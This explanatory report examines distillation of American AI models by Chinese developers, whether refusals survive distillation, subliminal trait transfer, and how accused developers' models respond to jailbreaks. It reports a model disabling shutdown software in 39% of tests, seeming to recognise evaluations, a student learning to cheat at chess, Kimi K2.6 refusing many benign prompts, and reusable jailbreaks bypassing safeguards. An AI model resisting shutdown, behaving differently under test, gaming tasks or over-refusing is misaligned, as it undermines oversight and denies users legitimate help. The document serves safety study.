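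The smallest student kept most of R1's performance on MATH but scored not far above chance in science. Epoch AI found the same difference when it estimated how much distillation had reduced pre-training computation. A distilled model could match an ordinary one on MATH with a hundredth of the computation or less, but on GPQA, a science benchmark, the reduction was only several-fold. This is probably because many mathematics problems can be solved with a method the student learns from examples, while science questions also require facts that a small model may not hold.

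Vector Institute's *DeepSeek R1* describes training these students with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on written examples, with no reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says in a footnote that they learned from R1's probabilities for each token, but that appears to be a mistake. Training on text makes the results more relevant to distillation attacks, which also work from text. DeepSeek still had an advantage over most attackers because it could see R1's full chains of thought.

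Savings on single benchmarks exaggerate the general gain, and Epoch AI has only rough evidence about broader abilities. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats that figure as an upper limit. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI takes to be distilled from larger ones, do almost as well as the larger models in many comparisons. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models are often worse at recalling facts, and distilled models in general may look better on popular benchmarks than they are in use.

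Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less computation, though it describes the evidence for this as patchy. It doubts that the savings make up for many Chinese companies' roughly tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

### Imitation and practice

Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training since R1, and Lambert thinks this makes distillation less important. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and a teacher's text can't replace them. Epoch AI calculates that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's first round of reinforcement learning for R1, at least five times Lambert's estimate of the tokens in all the Claude exchanges.

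*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the case more strongly. It describes distilled text as mostly a "cold start" that gives a model enough skill for reinforcement learning to work on, and says the large gains come afterwards. DeepSeek showed that the cold start was optional by training R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1, with reinforcement learning directly on a base model. R1-Zero was less efficient to train and somewhat erratic, but it could reason. The researcher has an interest in the question because Zyphra also distils from other models.

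DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1-Zero supports the claim about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the base model's pre-training text was free of other models' writing.

Copying and practice can overlap, because a teacher can help a student model during practice as well as before it. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student consults a teacher that returns only text, then learns from its own attempts, which are scored in light of that advice. The full method scored 59.8 on the study's main test, compared with 55.4 for a student that only imitated the teacher's advice and 52.1 for one that learned from its unaided successes. The method also raised the scores of two students, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters,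 by 4 to 10 points on two outside tests of programming and computer work. The experiment used far smaller models than those of the accused companies.

Lambert calls Anthropic's concern fair but doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese models can do after post-training. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on Moonshot's Kimi K3, a view that conflicts with the September advisory. Kimi K3 was in public use by 20 July, less than six weeks after Fable 5's release. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 data in a last round of fine-tuning, but it had no time to base the model on that data.

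A student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that a version of Claude Sonnet once overtook the larger Claude Opus, partly, he believes, because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. Lebovic (2026) disputes the White House's statement that distilled models fall short of the original in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*. He writes that the statement was true until recently, but that Z.AI's GLM 5.1 is an exception in cybersecurity.

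### Models that name the wrong maker

Some Chinese models say that an American company made them, and many people take this as proof of distillation. Researchers tried to measure distillation by asking well-known models questions meant to expose contradictions about their identity, and by comparing how similar the models' answers were. Several Chinese models named foreign developers as their makers. The researchers concluded that most of the models they tested were highly distilled, except for Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao, a Chinese model.

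They also found stronger signs of distillation in base models than in finished assistants. This suggests a more innocent explanation for some of the slips. Base models learn mainly from web text, which has included a great deal of ChatGPT's writing since 2022. A model that hasn't been trained to give its own name may answer questions about its identity with the name that most often follows such questions in its data.

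American models also misidentify themselves. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, tested 27 models and found identity confusion in about a quarter of them. They also cite a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be a model from Baidu. The confused models wrote quite differently from the models they named, so Li and colleagues attributed the confusion to hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Their test is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it could easily miss a developer that fine-tuned its model on some of another model's replies.

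*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes an experiment in which researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from teachers such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then removed every answer that mentioned a model or an AI company. Open models fine-tuned on the remaining answers often began to identify as GPT or Claude. Distillation can therefore cause a model to misidentify itself, even in an amount that would add almost nothing to its abilities.

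The question came up again in July 2026, when users reported that Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.2 had called themselves Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning. Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim tested both models in *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* and named distillation and contaminated training data as possible causes. A news report reposted by SoylentNews gives some of their results. Telling GLM 5.2 that it was Claude reduced its rate of deceptive answers in one test from over 60% to 22%, but other helpful personas also made it more honest. Kimi K3 took the name but otherwise behaved much as before. Berczi and Kim conclude that the models' weights contain Claude's idea of itself, but say this does not prove distillation.

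### Why outsiders can't isolate the gain

The obvious way to measure what distillation contributed would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that nobody outside the companies can do this because it would require the Chinese developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled replies, which are scattered across several American providers. CNAS adds that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the answer might soon be out of date because the methods keep changing.

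The cost could be lower for the developers themselves. If they used the replies only in fine-tuning, they could repeat that stage without redoing pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about $1 million of computing. Post-training has grown since then, but a company that distils at scale has probably run smaller comparisons of this kind and knows roughly how much capability it gains, though it has no reason to publish the results.

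Outsiders can't determine from benchmark scores how much capability a model gained through distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to extract, but so would spending limited resources on skills that customers pay for.

The gap in overall ability is just as ambiguous. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank SCSP, takes approximate values from an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead over Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP says it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much is due to Chinese engineering and how much to distillation. According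 to the September advisory, Chinese companies were distilling American models during the year the lead grew, so other factors matter too.

CNAS relies instead on the companies' behaviour. Capable firms in a fiercely competitive market have put a lot of effort into distillation, and CNAS argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" if this were not working. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that distillation is worth the effort. But Lambert points out that getting access to a banned American model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. Chinese companies would therefore have good reason to distil even if it supplied only a modest part of their models' ability.

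## Do a teacher's safeguards pass to its student?

Refusal is the only safeguard a student model could learn from its teacher's text. Researchers have found that students seldom learn to refuse by accident, and that fine-tuning often weakens any refusals they already had. Developers have had more success when they deliberately teach refusals through distillation, but this doesn't work reliably.

### How refusals drop out of the data

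The campaigns that Anthropic described in February concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, so Claude probably refused few of the prompts.

A program that checks code by running it will reject a refusal, and a model that grades replies for helpfulness will probably give it a low score. Anthropic could not see how the Chinese companies filtered their data, so it is only an inference that they discarded refusals. But an ordinary quality filter would remove most refusals even if nobody designed it to.

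This example uses invented figures to show how few refusals might be left after filtering. A developer collects a million replies, runs the code in them, and checks the mathematics and science answers against known solutions. A grading model then removes 95% of the refusals among the replies to general questions.

| Prompts (invented data) | Replies collected | Refusals among them | Replies kept | Refusals kept |
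|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 600,000 | 300 | 450,000 | 0 |
| Mathematics and science | 300,000 | 100 | 220,000 | 0 |
| General questions | 100,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,400 | 750,000 | 50 |

One reply in 15,000 is now a refusal, and refusals tend to be short. If they average 100 tokens and the other replies average 1,000, refusals make up about one token in 150,000. Fine-tuning minimises the total loss over all those tokens, so the 50 refusals have almost no influence on the result. Most would probably concern everyday matters such as medical advice, and perhaps one or two would concern pathogens.

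A developer that wants its model to refuse requests uses far more examples. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek trained a safety grader on 106,000 prompts marked safe or unsafe, then used it in a round of reinforcement learning on R1.

Distillation can also weaken the refusals that the student already had. In nearly every example in the collected data, a model does what the user asked. Training on thousands of these examples makes the student more likely to comply, and the data contains almost no refusals to counteract this. Researchers call the general problem catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on a new task loses some of what it learned before.

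### Harmless training can erode refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting in three small models that already had refusal training. They paired each student with a larger teacher from the same family, such as Llama-3.2-3B with Llama-3.1-8B, and trained the student on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers. The student learned partly from the data set's answers and partly from the teacher's probabilities for each token.

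Budathoki and colleagues also varied the format of the training text. They trained some students with a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and others on the same text without it. They then tested all the students with the template, which is how chatbots normally run.

The results below are attack success rates, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are standard collections of such prompts. The fourth column is a control in which the student trained on the data set's answers, without a teacher.

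| Student | Test | Before training | No teacher, chat template | Distilled, no template | Distilled, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
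| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation with the chat template made every student less safe on both tests, and the Llama student's failures on HarmBench more than tripled. But the control reduced safety just as much for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation was clearly worse than the control only on HarmBench, for Llama and Gemma. Much of the loss of safety therefore came from further training on helpful answers, regardless of who wrote them.

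Budathoki and colleagues think the chat markers matter because a model's refusals are tied to them, so training on harmless conversations in the same format overwrites the link. They looked for evidence in the refusal direction, the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, which helps determine whether it refuses. After distillation without the template, Gemma's refusal direction had a similarity of 0.99 to the original, where 1 means identical. With the template, the similarity fell to 0.53, and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts shrank by about half.

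The explanation is incomplete. Most of the damage disappeared when only one of the two models used the template. Llama's rate on HarmBench was 39.8% when both the student and the teacher used it, 13.4% when only the student did, and 11.4% when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most, but the two lower figures are close together, and Llama also became much less safe when neither model used the template. The damage seems to depend more on whether the two formats match.

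Attackers usually have only the teacher's text, while these students were also trained on its probabilities. The control still shows a loss without them, so the forgetting doesn't depend on them.

### Training on a safe teacher's refusals

A developer could try to prevent the loss by collecting refusals. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tests this approach. The researchers sent about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and, like a distillation attacker, received only its text replies. They fine-tuned three open models on those replies, then tested them on 3,150 other harmful prompts. On that test, o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time.

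| Student | Before | Trained on all the replies | Trained only on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students ended up further from their teacher after training on its answers. Llama's increase was not statistically significant, but Gemma's and Qwen's recurred when the researchers repeated the training. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also got worse, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

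Part of the problem was the kind of answer o1-mini gave. Another model classified 57% of the replies as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe but engage with the topic, for instance by discussing a controversial piece of history. A student trained on thousands of boundary answers can learn to engage with dangerous-looking prompts without learning where to stop, because its training data includes the answers but not the reasoning behind them.

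Removing the boundary answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they had been at the start, but Gemma still ended up less safe. Refusals can therefore pass from one company's model to another's through text alone, if the developer asks thousands of harmful questions and keeps only the plainest refusals. The training also made the students worse at arithmetic. Llama's score on a school-level test fell from 70% to 61%, so a company interested mainly in capability has a reason to skip this training.

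A student can also remain unsafe when it is trained on a teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. The 2025 paper *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* describes training students on DeepSeek-R1's safe responses, including the reasoning. The students still produced harmful answers, which the paper traced to the reasoning. Some of it did not identify a request as harmful, and some went back and forth on whether to help. A developer that checks only the final answers would miss both problems.

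### The students DeepSeek made itself

The small models that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 of R1's examples are a less controlled but more realistic test. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models and found that these students were consistently less safe than their base models. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found reduced safety in every safety test it ran on a distilled R1 model, and recommends further safety training after distillation.

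DeepSeek seems not to have given R1's students any safety training. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no record of it, although R1 itself had gone through a round of training with a safety grader. DeepSeek trained the students on the 800,000 examples it had also used to fine-tune R1. That fine-tuning apparently came before the round with the safety grader, so the students may never have been trained on the behaviour that round produced.

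Li and colleagues' comparison with base models included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. DeepSeek built the corresponding student from Llama-3.1-8B, which lacked that further training, so the student may never have had those refusals to lose. The result still counts against the idea that refusals pass along with reasoning, because 800,000 examples gave the students much of R1's mathematical ability without making them safe.

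### Subliminal learning

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in its training text. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal.

More complicated habits can pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered a Qwen model so that it cheated at a computer chess task. Students trained only on its number sequences and its probabilities for each number tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the model before training.

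A student might inherit caution from a safe teacher, even if the developer removed every refusal from the training data, or carelessness from an unsafe one. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured the second possibility.

They took two models with refusal training, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and weakened their refusals to varying degrees by changing their internal activity. Each weakened model then answered harmless prompts drawn from a set of 1,000. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, and trained a control student on the normal model's answers to the same prompts. They tested every model on 100 harmful requests and calculated a transfer ratio from the attack success rates:

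transfer ratio = (student of weakened teacher − control student) ÷ (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's weakness passed to the student, and a ratio of 1 means that all of it did. The most heavily weakened Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92% of the requests, compared with 4% for the normal teacher, a difference of 88 percentage points. Its student gave unsafe answers to 60%, compared with 6% for the control student, a difference of 54 points. The ratio is therefore 54 ÷ 88, or 0.61.

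| Degree of weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| 0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while the Qwen student became steadily less safe from the start. The ratios are rough because there were only 100 test prompts, and 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs were garbled at the highest setting.

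In each pair, the student began as an exact copy of the teacher. The ratios apply best to fine-tuning an open-weight model on the outputs of an altered version of that same model. They can't be used to predict what a Chinese model would learn from Claude, which has strong refusals and a different starting point. König and colleagues also didn't test whether a safe teacher can pass its caution to an unsafe copy through harmless answers.

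### Does it work between rival companies?

Cloud and colleagues found that the love of owls passed only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. It didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same limit when they trained a Qwen teacher to count letters. A student from the same base model improved from 27% to as much as 60% after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Nvidia's Nemotron, trained on a Qwen teacher's answers, scored 9.5%, almost the same as a control's 9.3%. Direct practice raised Nemotron's score to 81%, so it was able to learn the task.

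Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The vector slightly changes everything the model writes, including lists of numbers. A student with the same internal layout can best imitate those changes by learning the same vector, which also gives it the love of cats. Another company's model arranges its concepts differently, so imitating the same text doesn't lead it to the same vector.

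Later experiments found that the effect can also occur, more weakly, when teacher and student are different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models and counted how often a student's liking for an animal rose above that of every control. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. It happened in 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports a weak effect between models from different companies. After training on numbers generated by a Qwen teacher, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57% to 80%.

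Rival companies hardly ever meet the original condition. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so a Chinese developer can't start from them, and the accused companies pre-train their own models. The one clear exception in the September advisory is OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has open weights, but the student would still have to be another copy of gpt-oss to meet the condition.

Ordinary prose may transmit traits better than numbers do. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites other researchers' finding that traits pass between model families more readily through natural language, which is what distillation attacks collect. Transfer also occurred between different companies' models in the experiment where open models began to call themselves GPT or Claude after training on answers that never mentioned either. A little of Claude's caution could conceivably pass this way. But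 a model picks up a name much more easily than a reliable sense of which requests to refuse, and the transfers between families in the animal experiments were mostly too weak to replace refusal training.

### Teaching safety on purpose

Developers can use distillation to improve refusals, and they don't always need another company's model. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) made a teacher from the student by strengthening its refusal direction until it refused every request, including harmless ones.

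Copying that teacher completely would have made the student useless. SafeSteer therefore picks out the 50 tokens whose probabilities rise most consistently when the teacher refuses. These include opening words such as "Sorry" and words that explain the refusal, such as "illegal". The student then writes its own answers to just 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's for those 50 tokens only.

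SafeSteer cut Qwen2.5-7B's average attack success rate over seven safety tests from 4.6% to 1.5%, and barely changed its average score on tests of general ability. Llama-3-8B's average attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%. SafeSteer takes few resources to apply, but it can only strengthen refusals a model already has, and the researchers tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

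Deliberative alignment aims to teach a model why it should refuse. A stronger model receives a harmful prompt and the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The developer removes the policy, discards unsafe answers, and fine-tunes the student on the reasoning and the refusal. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers and six students, using about 41,000 prompts.

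The students learned to reason about safety, but unevenly. Larger teachers gave safer answers but did not reliably produce safer students. The choice of teacher also affected general ability. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, lost about half its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

Students also kept unsafe habits from before the training. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal activity tended to look more like that of the model before training than when it answered safely. Failures were also inconsistent. A student that had failed on a question once often answered it safely in more than half of eight attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore chose the safest of eight answers, which cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average, but this reduction came from the selection and not from distillation.

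Even a filter can be distilled if the developer has access to it. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes training a model to behave as though a separate guard program were checking its answers. The resulting model can run on a phone or laptop, but it inherits some weaknesses from both the original model and the guard. A distillation attacker could not easily do the same with Claude's filters, because the attacker cannot query them separately.

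### Is a distilled model "unlikely to retain those safeguards"?

Anthropic's prediction is right about Claude's own refusals. A distiller that asks Claude about programming collects almost no refusals, and subliminal learning between different base models is too weak to make up for the missing examples. A developer that wanted Claude's refusals would have to send it thousands of harmful prompts, which would probably get the developer's accounts banned.

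The students in these experiments lost only part of their protection, so Anthropic goes too far when it adds that dangerous capabilities can spread with many protections "stripped out entirely", if it means to include refusals. Even in the worst HarmBench result, the Llama student gave safe answers to about 60% of the harmful prompts. The protection it lost came from its own refusal training, not its teacher's, and harmless fine-tuning without any teacher caused some of the same loss.

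It is unclear how far these results apply to the accused companies' models. Most of the students had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers usually trained small add-ons to the weights instead of the whole model. The companies' models are far larger, and their developers mix the distilled replies with other training data, which may include refusals they wrote themselves. Size alone may not protect these models, since the 12- to 14-billion-parameter students of o1-mini also got worse.

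The order of training matters more. Researchers usually tested students straight after distillation, but a company can add refusal training before it releases a model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation had made the R1 students less safe, but that extra safety training then made them safer than the models they had started from, with no notable loss of reasoning ability. Anthropic's claim therefore describes newly distilled students well but is a poor guide to finished models whose developers have worked on safety.

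## How do the accused developers' models respond to dangerous requests?

The newest models from the accused developers refuse most openly harmful requests, but testers can often get round the refusals with a jailbreak. Whether the answers would then help anyone depends on the model's knowledge. People who call a Chinese model unsafe may mean that it complies with openly harmful requests, that it is easy to jailbreak, or that it has dangerous knowledge, and a model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

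### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Two organisations do much of the public testing. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, asks Chinese and American models for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates Chinese models.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of the model that Moonshot released in autumn 2026. FAR.AI also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in its *Security Stress Test*. The most detailed government report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, summarises an earlier comparison of DeepSeek and American models in its announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

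| Model | Tester and date | Plain harmful requests | With a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Struppek and colleagues, November 2026 | 0.3% answered | Up to 99.4% answered |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July 2026 | Most hacking requests refused | Most hacking requests refused |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | *Security Stress Test*, 2026 | None answered | 98% to 100% answered |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST, September 2025 | – | 94% answered |
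| American reference models | NIST, September 2025 | – | 8% answered |

The table can't be used to rank the Chinese models against each other, because the testers used different requests and jailbreaks. It does show that a single "safety score" would be misleading for Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both refuse almost all dangerous requests when asked directly, so they have evidently had refusal training, but jailbreaks remove nearly all of that protection.

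FAR.AI used the same jailbreak on Kimi K3.1 Pro for every request. A reusable jailbreak is worse than one that must be tailored to each question, because one skilled person can find it and many unskilled people can then copy it. FAR.AI also found that a jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Mindgard, an AI security testing company, got past the safety limits of two other Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, in July 2026. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez*, a Romanian account of a BBC report, Mindgard didn't check whether the dangerous answers would work in practice. Moonshot replied that its internal evaluations showed a high refusal rate for dangerous requests. Both companies could be right if Moonshot was counting plain requests, made without any attempt to get past the limits. Mindgard also says that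 it wrote to Moonshot on 27 July and heard back only after the BBC got in touch.

GLM-5.2 did better. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious hacking requests, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. GLM-5.2 refused most requests both times, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 was much less careful when nobody stated a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on browser software, and it never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. Refusing isn't always the right response, because security researchers do this work legitimately, but an attacker can leave out the motive.

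GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but far more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

The American models also had an extra layer of protection in the biology comparison. CAISI tested Claude and GPT models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public gets them, but ran the Chinese models from their weights on its own servers, with no added filters. This fairly represents what a determined user would face in each case, but it doesn't show how much the models themselves differ. Z.AI may run filters on its own service, which CAISI didn't test.

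The 2025 DeepSeek comparison found a very large difference between DeepSeek and American models under pressure. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models.

These older results still influence the debate. In August 2026, an article in Just Security called the safeguards of Chinese models "consistently weak" and cited a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. That result probably comes from the 2025 tests, in which case the model had been jailbroken. "Consistently" is too strong for 2026, given GLM-5.2's results on hacking requests and the plain refusals by Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

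According to the same article, CAISI has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025: two on DeepSeek, two on Moonshot and one on Z.AI. None is about Alibaba or MiniMax, the two companies Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaigns.

### When a refusal rate misleads

A model can score well on a test made up entirely of harmful prompts by refusing nearly everything. On RefusalBench, a public ranking that mixes dangerous prompts with benign ones, Kimi K2.6 had a refusal rate of about 95%, but it refused dangerous prompts at a rate only 9 percentage points higher than benign ones. Refusing so many benign prompts would frustrate legitimate users and give them a good reason to look for a version with the refusals removed.

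A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and warned that the model often seemed to recognise them. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests. When warned of a shutdown, it still disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when Fangcun told it to allow the shutdown. These tests checked whether the model stays under control when working as an agent, so they aren't evidence of how it would answer a question about pathogens.

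In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also says that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is a reason to test more widely, but it isn't evidence of a hidden fault in any particular model.

### Ability in dangerous fields

Most of the recent public tests of dangerous ability measure hacking, and the results depend heavily on the task. In November 2026 A Security, an Israeli company, had models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Both matched or beat the five American models tested, which were from Google, OpenAI and xAI and did not include Claude. Each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 to find with DeepSeek and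 at least $9.54 with the American models.

Kimi K3 was much further behind the best American models on harder work in July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI had switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
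|---|---|---|---|
| Browser attacks that gained the most serious level of control, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a simulated attack on a company network, out of 32 | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |

In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so a real company would be harder to break into. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

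UK AISI has also found that open-weight models are closer to the frontier on narrow cyber tasks than on broader ones, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests in its headline that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. This is plausible because American companies' filters keep many answers about attacks out of a distiller's data. But the British and American testers didn't examine how Moonshot trained the model, and a shortage of computing power could also explain the weakness.

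There is less public evidence on biology, and it is older. CNAS's report *Red Lines*, as translated by the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), gives DeepSeek's R1, which dates from January 2025, a score of 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of general science, CAISI measured the more recent GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. These scores suggest that the gap in biology knowledge between Chinese and American models may be small, but they don't measure practical help with a weapon. Measuring that requires trials with people.

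CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. A model eight months behind is likely to be more capable than the frontier models of a year earlier, so weak safeguards on it can still matter.

### What publishing the weights changes

All of the jailbreak results above are for models with their refusal training intact, but someone who downloads the weights doesn't have to leave it intact. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only what they could achieve with prompts.

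Many people lack the skill or motive to remove a model's refusals, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns about highly motivated attackers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for measuring what a model will do without its safeguards, cites earlier work in which further training removed even safeguards that their designers had called tamper-resistant.

A developer's filters and account checks don't cover downloaded copies of its model, and the developer can't repair a weak safeguard in those copies. Moonshot can block FAR.AI's jailbreak on its own service once it learns of the method, but a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro will remain vulnerable unless its user updates it.

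Kimi K3.1 Pro's size gives some protection, because a model with around 3 trillion parameters is far too large for a home computer. But people can rent access to a model that large from a hosting company, which may not add a filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) set out to compare Moonshot's own filtered service with the same model's weights on another company's servers, without that filter. Step-by-step reasoning was on in the first and off in the second, so any difference between them can't be attributed to the filter alone.

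The House Homeland Security Committee says that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Most of it is presumably ordinary business, but the developer cannot see whether a copy is being run by a bank or an attacker.

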